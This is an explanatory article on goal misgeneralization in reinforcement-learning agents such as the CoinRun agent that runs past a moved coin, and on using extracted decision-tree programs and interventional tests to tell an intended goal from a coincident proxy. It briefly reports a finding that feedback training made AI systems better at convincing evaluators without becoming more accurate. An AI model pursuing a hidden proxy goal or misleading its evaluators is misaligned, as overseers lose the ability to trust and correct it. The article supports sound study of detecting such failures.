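# Telling an RL agent's intended goal from a coincident proxy by reading an extracted program

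## The CoinRun agent and the question put to a program

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its surroundings, called the state, and picks one of a fixed set of actions. The surroundings change in response, and the agent sometimes receives a number, called the reward, which the designers set up to be high when things go as they want. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn states into actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a large array of numerical weights, and a person can learn almost nothing by inspecting them.

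Training adjusts those weights to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in a run, with later rewards counting for less. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the return as the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.999, a common setting, a reward at step 500 is worth about 0.61 of the same reward at the start. Training raises the average return over the training distribution, which consists of the situations the designers let the agent practise in and how often each occurs. A training score estimates the average return only over that distribution.

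The guiding case is CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen before. A generator produces each level from a seed number, so the supply is practically endless. The character starts at the far left and must get past fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. A single coin lies at the far right, and collecting it brings the only reward. The level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. The policy receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character.

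Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on few levels memorised them. After training on 100 levels, agents scored about 99 percent on those levels and about 67 percent on new ones. With an unlimited supply of levels, the better of their two main networks reached 98 percent on both training and new levels, which by the field's usual standard means it had learned the game.

### What happened when the coin moved

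In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) tested what a CoinRun agent had learned to pursue. They trained it on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin at the far right as in the original game, then ran it on new levels with the coin at a random but reachable spot. The agent still cleared the obstacles and reached the far end, but it usually ran past the coin, picking it up only when it lay in the agent's path. Langosco, Koch and colleagues later presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and "goal misgeneralization" became the usual name for the problem.

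An agent that runs through a whole level will hit many coins by accident, so the share of coins it collects is weak evidence by itself that it is seeking them. In *CoinRun*, a paper written mainly to present their company's own remedy, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with the same recipe and tested it on 50,000 levels with a moved coin. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a baseline that only switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the gap of 3.63 points to the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level they show, the trained agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

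*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provides a cleaner control by repeating the CoinRun experiment and then making the coin invisible. The agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. This comparison changes only the picture of the coin, whereas the baseline of Armstrong and colleagues is a different and clumsier player, so its score mixes two effects. The replication also used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and it averaged over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes, so the original result is unlikely to be a quirk of one set-up.

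Both groups also varied the training levels. Shah and colleagues spread the coin evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of the level, so it was on average a tenth of the level's length from the end. Agents trained this way collected coins anywhere in a level. Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of training levels and left it at the far right in the rest. The higher the percentage, the less often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end.

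The effect of placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels is less clear than later citations suggest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe it as enough to prevent the failure, but a reader with the user name adamShimi saw in the same plot a drop to about a third. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as random coins became more common. These comments appear under the forum post that accompanied the paper, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr is Koch's user name). The share needed also differs between games. In three maze games of their own, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training needed levels where the two goals conflicted to make up about 1 percent of the total in one game and about 10 percent in the other two.

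Still, these runs show that the same kind of network, under the same kind of training, can produce an agent that goes for the coin. The original agent did not learn to do this because its training levels never required it.

### Goal misgeneralization and two other failures

The intended goal is what the designers meant the agent to pursue, which in CoinRun is reaching the coin. A proxy is another feature or goal that correlates with the intended one in training but can diverge from it later, such as the end of the level. Two features are coincident when their values match in all or nearly all training states, as the positions of the coin and the level's end do in the original CoinRun.

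An agent can learn a proxy that does not perfectly match the intended goal in training. Koch and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze where it earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it did not need.

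Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. Armstrong and colleagues express this using two rewards, R for the intended goal and R′ for reaching the proxy. In the training environments, maximisers of R and R′ behave alike, and the agent behaves approximately like both. In the test environments, the two maximisers behave differently, and the agent matches the maximiser of R′. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the same ambiguity for agents in general, where two goals can be impossible to tell apart by behaviour during training and still lead to different behaviour outside it.

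Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little more training would enable it to perform the task well. Without this condition, an agent that could never have learned to find coins would count as having the wrong goal, when it actually lacks a skill. The runs with randomly placed coins come close to showing that the CoinRun agent meets the condition, though those runs used new agents instead of retraining the old one.

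None of these definitions of "goal" implies that the network contains a representation of the coin or the wall. Koch and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. An agent that acts at random has no goal in this sense.

Failures of competence look different from competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead swapped the partner for one that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully from penalty to penalty. This was much worse than standing still, which incurs no penalties. CoinRun agents can also lose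 their competence, as Langosco and colleagues show with a change in image contrast.

A third problem is a badly specified reward, where the designers reward the wrong behaviour and the agent learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make them more accurate. Koch and colleagues point out that, in practice, an agent that exploits a bad reward scores high on it, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores low on the reward once the setting changes. CoinRun's reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin, but the training levels were consistent with more than one goal.

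### What a readable program would have to settle

Designers who already suspect that the agent is heading for the end of the level can test this without a program by moving the coin, as Koch and colleagues did. The hard cases are proxies that nobody has thought of. Shah and colleagues say the core difficulty with more varied training as a remedy is that someone has to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a training method that seeks out the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. Nobody has to name the proxy in advance, but training must be able to reach levels where the proxy and the intended goal conflict. They concede that other assumptions may be necessary when no such level is within reach.

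The evidence so far does not point to a simple rule for predicting the agent's choice from general knowledge of how networks learn. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It chose the star almost every time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents on mazes with objects of various shapes and colours, and found that shape tended to influence the choice more strongly than colour. They also found that a preference from a first stage of training can persist through a second stage with a different goal object. Their method predicts such preferences from the training history with good accuracy, but in a deliberately small world where the researchers chose the features and knew the whole history.

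Looking inside the network can also mislead. An earlier visual analysis of a CoinRun agent seemed to show that it attached value to the coin, but when jbkjr and Langosco ran the same network on levels where the coin had been moved, it ran past the coin, as their own agent had.

An extracted program is a decision tree, a list of rules or a short piece of code that researchers fit to a trained policy so that it chooses the same actions. Unlike the policy itself, ​it can be read from top to bottom. The question is whether someone with only the trained agent and such a program can tell, before deployment, which of two coincident features the agent follows.

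In an invented and much simplified version of CoinRun, where positions count squares from the left, the two possible answers might look as follows.

```
# Program A: follows the coin
if obstacle_ahead:          jump
elif coin_x > agent_x:      move right
else:                       move left

# Program B: follows the end of the level
if obstacle_ahead:          jump
elif end_x > agent_x:       move right
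else:                       move left
```

Program A uses `coin_x` where program B uses `end_x`, and they are otherwise identical. In a training level 40 squares long, the coin lies at the end, so both values equal 40 and the programs choose the same action at every step. If the coin is moved to square 10 and the character is at square 12 with no obstacle ahead, A moves left and B moves right. This is a separating state, meaning one in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different actions. If the coin is at square 25 and the character is still at 12, both programs move right, so moving the coin does not make every state a separating one. This partly explains why an agent that heads for the end of the level still collects so many displaced coins.

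A third possible program may be closer to the real agent than either of these. It jumps at obstacles, otherwise moves right, and has no reference to the coin or the end of the level. Koch and colleagues describe the CoinRun failure as the simple action "move right" replacing the reward. Someone reading this program would see that the coin plays no part in it, but would not find another goal named there.

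A high training score cannot distinguish A from B, because the two programs make the same moves and earn the same reward on every training level. The 98 percent that Cobbe and colleagues measured on unseen levels would not distinguish them either, because the generator also put the coin at the far right of those levels.

The same coincidence affects the fitting of the program. On states from such levels, programs A and B are equally good at imitating an agent that heads for the end of the level.

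## How a program is extracted from a trained policy

Most extracted programs start out as decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that each compare a feature of the state with a number, as in `obstacle_distance <= 1.5`. The result determines which branch to follow, and every branch ends in a leaf that gives an action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 34 works up to 2024 that fit a readable substitute to an opaque policy. Half of them use a decision tree, far more than any other form.

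### Growing a tree with CART

The usual way to fit such a tree is CART (classification and regression trees), an algorithm that Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984. It takes a table in which each row holds a recorded state's feature values and the action chosen in that state by the oracle, the trained policy that the program has to imitate.

CART begins with all the rows in one group and looks for the single test that best separates the actions. It measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity:

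G = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of the group's rows that have action k. A group with only one action has an impurity of 0, and an even mix of two actions has an impurity of 0.5. For every feature, CART tries the midpoints between neighbouring values as thresholds, which covers every way a threshold can divide the rows. It computes the impurity on each side of the split and averages the two, giving the larger side more weight. The feature and threshold with the lowest average become the test, and CART repeats the search in each of the two new groups.

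Suppose the table has 100 rows from the simplified CoinRun, with "move right" in 60 of them and "jump" in 40. The impurity is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. Testing for an obstacle within 1.5 squares puts 38 jumps and 2 moves right on one side, and 2 jumps and 58 moves right on the other. The two sides have impurities of 0.095 and 0.064, with a weighted average of 0.077. Testing whether the character has passed square 20 might leave the same 60:40 mix on both sides. That would not reduce the impurity, so CART would choose the obstacle test.

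CART stops splitting a group when all its rows have the same action, or when the tree reaches a limit on its depth or number of leaves. In CoinRun, if the obstacle test separated the actions perfectly, so that the agent moved right in every recorded state without an obstacle, CART would not add another test, and neither the coin nor the end of the level would appear in the tree.

CART is also greedy. It picks each split for its immediate gain and never revises it, so a different first test might have led to a smaller or more accurate tree.

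### Collecting states with DAgger

The simplest way to fill the table, known as behaviour cloning, is to run the oracle, record what it does and fit a tree once. When the tree then acts by itself, a single mistake can take it to states that the oracle never visited. The table has no entries for those states, so further mistakes are likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that an imitator that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the error rate stayed constant.

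Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Applied to trees, it works as follows:

1. Run the oracle in the training environment and record each state with the oracle's action.
2. Fit a tree, called the student, to these records.
3. Run the student in the same environment and record the states it reaches.
4. Compute the action the oracle would take in each of those states, and add these state-action pairs to the records.
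5. Fit a new student to all the records so far and return to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the user keeps the student that does best in validation. Ross and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the error measure, the number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T instead of T². They also allow the oracle to take some steps in later rounds, but the plain version above often worked best in their experiments.

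From the second round on, the student's actions determine which states enter the table, and the oracle only supplies the labels. In CoinRun, an early student that jumps too late ends up against walls that the oracle always clears, and the next student learns what the oracle does there. But the levels still come from the training generator, so no number of DAgger rounds would produce a state with the coin anywhere but at the far right.

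The outcome can be different when two features coincide only because of how the oracle behaves. For example, if the oracle always picks up a key before it reaches a door, it is never at the door without the key. An imperfect student may miss the key and reach the door without it, and the table will then contain the oracle's action for that state.

Behaviour cloning is still used, for example in *ReShap* (2026), which fits its trees to all the states that the trained policy visits, on the grounds that this keeps them faithful to what the agent does. This is reasonable if the program will be read but never run, because the student's own mistakes then don't matter. The main evidence for DAgger is about running the program. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted about 40,000 small policies to existing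 networks and found that DAgger's students earned more reward than those from behaviour cloning.

### Weighting the states by what is at stake

DAgger counts every disagreement with the oracle equally, although some cost far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, correct for this with a method called VIPER. It uses the oracle's action values, written Q(s, a), which estimate the return from taking action a in state s and following the oracle from then on. V(s) is the value of the oracle's own choice. Each state then receives the weight

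w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the loss from taking the worst action there instead of the oracle's.

At the edge of a lava pit, jumping might be worth 9 and walking on worth 0, so the weight is 9. On open ground, moving right might be worth 9 and the worst alternative 8.8, so the weight is 0.2. VIPER leaves CART unchanged. Before each fit, it draws a new table from the records with probabilities proportional to the weights, so the state at the lava's edge is 45 times as likely to be drawn as the one on open ground. This changes how much each recorded state counts but adds no states. For oracles without action values, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability the oracle gives each action.

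The aim was to produce smaller trees, which automatic tools can check for safety more easily. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) to reach a perfect score, and DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20 out of 21, they needed 127 and 3,459 respectively. The oracle took images as input, while the tree used a short list of positions and speeds. An extracted program can therefore use different inputs from the network it imitates, which is essential for CoinRun, where the policy receives only pixels.

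Bastani and colleagues also prove a better performance bound for the general weighted method than for DAgger. The proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees do not have, so the evidence for VIPER itself comes from the experiments.

### INTERPRETER, from oracle to Python

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) combines these parts in a method called INTERPRETER, which outputs ordinary Python code. For Atari games, the method starts from lists of object coordinates instead of pixels. It drops features that never change, then adds the difference between each pair of remaining features as a new feature.

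The differences let a tree compare two objects directly. Program A in the simplified CoinRun tests whether `coin_x > agent_x`. A tree that can only compare one feature at a time with a fixed number has to approximate this with a series of tests, one for each stretch of the level. With `coin_x - agent_x` as a feature, it needs only one test. Trees that test combinations of features are called oblique. On the Atari games, no tree without the differences came close to the oracle's score, even with many nodes.

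INTERPRETER then runs the DAgger loop, with VIPER-style weights if the actions are discrete and action values are available. The oracle plays in the first round, and the latest tree plays in each later round. Each of the 10 rounds adds 10,000 transitions (single steps of play), so CART fits the tenth tree to 100,000 rows. The user sets the maximum number of leaves. A tree with K leaves has 2K − 1 nodes, and most of the reported trees have between 16 and 64.

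The method next evaluates all ten trees in the training environment and keeps the best one. Each test in that tree becomes an `if`-`else` statement, and each leaf becomes a `return` statement with an action. This translation involves no further learning. Finally, the method merges redundant branches. The whole process takes a few minutes, most of it spent running the environment.

With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their oracles on six of eight Atari games. They failed to control two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper.

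Kohler and colleagues also tested the weighting and found that it made little difference. On Pong, weighted and unweighted trees of the same size did about equally well, which contradicts the large gap that Bastani and colleagues had reported. Kohler and colleagues suggest that their oracles' action values may have been poor, or that using oblique tests or limiting the leaves instead of the depth may have removed the advantage. INTERPRETER also computes the weight differently, subtracting the worst action's value from the average over all actions, whereas Bastani and colleagues subtract it from the value of the oracle's choice.

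The weighted method did come out best on Atari in the later study of 40,000 policies. But only about 400 of those policies were for Atari games, and the scores pool trees with linear formulas and small neural networks, so it remains unclear whether weighting helps trees. Weighting hardly matters for telling a coin from the end of a level, since the weighted and unweighted methods draw on the same states.

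### Other methods, and what is in use now

Another way to extract a program is to search a small programming language. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) limits the search with a sketch, a grammar written by a person that restricts the program's form. The algorithm starts from a program that roughly imitates a neural oracle, generates similar programs, and keeps whichever comes closest to the oracle's outputs on a set of recorded histories. As in DAgger, it keeps adding histories from running the current program. For a simulated racing car with 29 sensors, it found an acceleration program that uses two of them.

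Other methods use no oracle. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write control programs while a separate optimiser tunes the numbers in them, and scores the results by reward alone. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) lists six other systems in which language models write policies or strategies as code. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves short lists of rules by mutation and selection. Researchers can also train decision trees directly on reward. In all these cases the program is the agent, so reading it reveals what that agent does but nothing about a neural network already trained on the same task.

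Methods published in 2026 for explaining an existing network still mostly fit trees to the oracle's actions. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies CART to 100,000 state-action pairs from a team of simulated drones. The resulting trees contain about 1,800 tests at a depth of 15, which suits automatic verification but is far too many for a person to read. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) handles continuous actions, such as a steering angle, using oblique trees with a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed action.

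VIPER is also still a standard baseline. *DiPRL* (2026), which trains programs directly, reports that VIPER matched its oracle on a simple pole-balancing task. On a harder task with a locked door, VIPER scored 0.55 and the oracle scored 0.97.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) reuses INTERPRETER's extraction step, lets the trees grow to as many as 1,024 leaves, and then prunes them. Its most successful technique removes the branches that the program visits least, as long as the reward does not fall too far. On the pole-balancing task, this reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance. Both the visit counts and the reward come from the ordinary environment. In a CoinRun program, a branch that mattered only when the coin lay somewhere unusual would therefore have no visits and would be among the first removed.

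### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is the share of states in which the program and the oracle choose the same action. The figure depends on which states someone checks, so the definition has to include their distribution. For a program P, an oracle π and a distribution of states D,

F_D(P, π) = Pr_{s∼D} [P(s) = π(s)].

Fidelity is estimated as the fraction of matches among n states drawn from D and not used in fitting. Farooq and Iqbal do this with 20,000 held-out pairs and report an average fidelity of 97.9 percent.

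Programs A and B from the simplified CoinRun show how much fidelity depends on D. If B is the oracle and A is the extracted program, fidelity is 100 percent on the training levels. If the coin moves and a tenth of the states are separating states, fidelity falls to 90 percent across all states and is zero on the separating states alone.

Fidelity is also different from reward. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy agrees with the oracle at all but one step and earns nothing, while another disagrees at all but one step and earns almost the full reward. Milder mismatches occur in practice. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a simple statistical model of a Ms. Pac-Man agent had a fidelity of 82.9 percent but played badly. A tree extracted from an agent for the game Road Runner outscored that agent with a fidelity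 of only 54.7 percent. Because the tree acts differently from the agent in almost half of the states, it is a poor guide to what the agent follows, even though it may play better.

Even perfect fidelity does not show which features the oracle uses. Kohler and colleagues also applied INTERPRETER to a fertiliser rule written by a human expert, so the oracle's logic was known. As they describe it, the rule applies set amounts of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The extracted program chose the same amount as the rule every time, but its tests compare the nitrogen level with the number of days since planting, the weight of the grain and the total mass of the plants. Kohler and colleagues include neither grain weight nor plant mass in their description of the rule.

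## What it means for a policy to condition on one feature and not the other

Whether a policy uses a feature is a question about the policy, and it has an answer even if nobody ever extracts a program from it. A policy conditions on a feature if changing that feature alone, with the rest of the state held fixed, changes the action in at least one state. Write a state as (f, r), where f is the value of the feature and r is everything else. The policy π conditions on the feature if there are two values f and f′ and some r for which

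π(f, r) ≠ π(f′, r).

If the policy picks its actions at random, the comparison is between the probabilities it gives them.

*Null importance* (2026) defines causal relevance in a similar way. Its measure is the largest difference between the distributions of the response when the feature is set from outside to different values. A feature is causally irrelevant if this difference is zero. This definition does not hold the other features fixed, so a feature's effects can cancel out. Suppose an agent jumps whenever exactly one of two lamps is lit, and the second lamp is lit at random half of the time. Switching the first lamp on or off leaves the chance of a jump at one half, although that lamp affects every decision. If the second lamp is held fixed, switching the first changes whether the agent jumps, so the effect is detected.

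### Three policies in a corridor

Without its obstacles, the simplified CoinRun is a corridor with the agent at square x, the coin at square c and the end at square e. In training c equals e, and the agent starts to the left of both. Three policies do equally well there, and they match the three programs considered earlier, minus the test for obstacles:

- Go to the coin: move right if c > x, otherwise left.
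- Go to the end: move right if e > x, otherwise left.
- Always go right.

Now put the coin at square 10 and the end at square 40.

| Policy | Before the coin (x = 5) | Between coin and end (x = 12) | Past the end (x = 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | right | left | left |
| Go to the end | right | right | left |
| Always go right | right | right | right |

At square 12, only the coin policy turns back. The end policy and the always-right policy differ only past the end, which a wall keeps the agent from reaching in the ordinary game. These two policies therefore choose the same action in every state the agent can reach, wherever the coin is. So moving only the coin can show that the agent does not follow the coin, but not whether it follows the end policy or the always-right policy.

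The definition classifies the policies the same way. If the agent is at 12 and the coin and the end are both at 40, moving the coin to 10 switches the coin policy's action from right to left and leaves the other policies' actions unchanged. If the coin stays at 10 and the end then moves from 40 to 11, the end policy's action also switches from right to left. Neither change affects the always-right policy, because it conditions on nothing.

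A correlation between a feature and the agent's actions is much weaker evidence that the policy conditions on that feature than a change in action when only that feature is changed. Suppose half of the training levels were mirror images, with the coin and the end of the level both at the far left. An agent heading for the end would go left in those levels and right in the others. Its actions would correlate perfectly with the coin's position, even though moving the coin alone would never change them.

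Nor does it settle the matter that the reward depended on the coin, since all three policies earned the same reward in training.

A network can also contain information about a feature that its task does not require. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks to classify pictures by shape, regardless of colour and texture. A simple decoder fitted to the trained networks' internal activity could still recover colour and texture better than chance. A decoder could also recover colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of one untrained network.

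### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who explain predictive models have long argued over a similar distinction. Many of them use Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a model's output into a share for each feature. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how the expected output changes with each, and averages over every possible order. The dispute is about what to assume for the features that are still hidden. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two options. The observational reading fills in the hidden features based on how they vary with the known ones in the data, while the interventional reading fills them in independently of the known ones.

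Suppose the end-following agent computes a target square equal to e. Levels are 30 squares long on average and this one is 40, so the target is 10 squares above its average. On the interventional reading, the end gets credit for all 10 and the coin gets 0. On the observational reading, the credit depends on which position is learned first. If it is the coin's, that reveals where the end is, so the expected target rises from 30 to 40 and the coin gets all 10. If it is the end's, the end gets all 10. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 5, so the coin gets half the credit even though the agent's calculation never uses it.

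Chen and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional share was zero, but its observational share was nonzero because it correlates with features the model used.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional reading is right in general. Chen and colleagues think it depends on the purpose. In their loan example, hypothetical applicants lowered their predicted risk of default much more by changing the features with the largest interventional shares. In a simulated search for the 40 of 1,000 genes that determined a drug response, using the observational shares identified more of the right genes. An applicant has to deal with the bank's model, while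 a biologist wants to understand the disease rather than the model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

We need the interventional reading for the CoinRun agent because we want to know what will drive its actions when the coin is no longer at the end of the level. The observational reading would mostly show that the coin and the end of the level occur together in training, which the designers already know.

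The main objection to the interventional reading, which Chen and colleagues credit to Frye and colleagues, is that it tests the model on impossible inputs. How much this matters depends on why the inputs are impossible. A coin in the middle of the level never occurs in training but may well occur in use, which is the case designers worry about. A coin beyond the end of the corridor would occur in neither. Under a fourth policy, the agent goes right if the coin or the end (or both) is to its right. When the coin lies inside the corridor, it can't be to the agent's right unless the end is too, so this policy acts exactly like "go to the end". It conditions on the coin only if levels with the coin outside the corridor count. Anyone claiming that a policy conditions on a feature therefore needs to specify the range of states, as they would for a fidelity figure.

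### Changing one feature and nothing else

When a policy's input is a picture, it is harder to change one feature alone. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about reinforcement learning agents that rested on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. It found more direct experimental evidence for only three. One popular claim was that agents playing Breakout, an Atari game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, learn to aim at a gap once they have opened one. A saliency map did highlight the gap, but when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the pattern of bricks, the map did not highlight the gap in its new place in the same way.

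They recommend changing the state of the game and letting the game redraw the picture, because blurring or painting over pixels can produce images that the game never would, and a network's response to those may mean little. They also warn against "fat-hand" interventions, such as moving the agent, which change more than the feature in question. In the corridor, moving the agent changes its distance to both the coin and the end, so a change of action would not show which distance mattered.

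Langosco and colleagues ran two such tests on their CoinRun agent, which consists of an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates the expected return from a state, and training uses these estimates to adjust the actor. To test the critic, they compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A saliency map of the critic was less conclusive because it highlighted the end wall and occasionally the coin. Langosco and colleagues note that, on that evidence alone, the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

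To test the actor, they made the end wall permeable, which creates states past the end that the ordinary game lacks. An actor aiming for the wall should stop there or come back. Instead, the actor continued through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far, even though the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. In terms of the corridor example, the actor behaves like "always go right", while the critic puts the highest value on reaching the end.

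The actor and the critic share the layers that process the image. Those layers must carry information about the wall, because the critic's estimates depend on it, but the actor does not use that information to decide when to stop. Anyone who tried to identify the agent's goal from the critic or the shared layers would have wrongly concluded that the policy pursues the wall.

The actor might not ignore the coin completely. The agent trained by Langosco and colleagues missed the coin less often than they estimated an agent that could not see it would. But the invisible-coin test by Shah and colleagues showed hardly any difference in reward, so any pull towards the coin is probably slight.

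### Colour, shape and the green channel

The features in a test may also be the wrong ones for describing the network. In the later version of the colour-or-shape maze by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way. This doesn't show that the agent ignores shape. Testing that would require giving it a choice between a yellow line and a yellow gem.

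Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that when the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, lines vanish about half of the time but gems only about a fifth. Swapping a line for a gem therefore changed visibility as well as shape. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. The first 100 differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and training levels. Most of them still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, while a few had no preference but found their way just as well. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line.

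An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green grid will also find a green line there, but not a red one. When offered a red line and a green line on a black background, agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that those agents used both grids. How strongly an agent favoured green over red accounted for about half of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). The apparent preference for colour over shape was thus largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel. The question of whether the agent follows colour or shape has no good answer if the network's feature is "bright in the green grid".

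### Policies that use both features

A policy can also condition on both features at once. Suppose the corridor agent heads for a weighted average of the two positions, moving right if 0.3c + 0.7e > x. With the coin at 10 and the end at 40, the average is 31. The agent goes right at square 12, like a policy that follows the end, but left at square 35, like one that follows the coin. Testing it in only one of these separating states would wrongly suggest that it conditions on a single feature.

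One remedy is to test many states and report the degree to which the policy relies on each feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) does this for image and data classifiers. It varies two features independently over a grid of 900 test inputs and computes a score from +1, if only the easier "shortcut" feature determines the output, to −1, if only the other does. For the corridor, we can count how often the policy follows the coin between squares 10 and 40. The weighted policy does so from 31 to 40, or 30 percent of the stretch, which matches the coin's weight of 0.3.

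A different policy can produce the same percentage. Suppose an agent goes back for the coin when the coin is within nine squares and otherwise heads for the end. It moves toward the coin between squares 10 and 19, which is again 30 percent of the stretch, but the weighted policy doesn't move toward the coin on any of those squares. Predicting either agent requires knowing when each feature counts as well as how often.

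Real agents switch in this way. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues ran the agent on about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted whether it would do so with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even when walking distance was held fixed, which suggests that the agent goes for cheese that looks close.

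Mini and colleagues also applied the test of conditioning inside the network. Eleven of its channels appeared to track the position of the cheese, and they replaced the activity of these channels with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely action at the point where the paths parted changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. This shows that the policy acts on the information about the cheese's position, which decoding that information from the network could not have shown.

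Sometimes the designers want the policy to switch from one feature to another. In a grid game by Shah and colleagues, apples give reward, monsters reduce it, and shields protect against monsters but give no reward. The best policy collects shields while monsters are present and apples once they are gone. One agent was trained only in 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present. In longer episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but less single-mindedly than an agent that always preferred shields would have. It had partly learned when to switch, so its goal lay between the intended one and the proxy.

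### What networks do with two features that agree

Evidence on how networks choose between redundant features comes mostly from classifiers. When Hermann and Lampinen let two features predict the label equally well, their networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. The features ranked in the same order by how easily a decoder could read them from the untrained networks. After training, the weaker feature often remained partly readable. In another task, the network relied more on an easily computed feature that matched the label 80 percent of the time than on a harder one that matched it 90 percent of the time.

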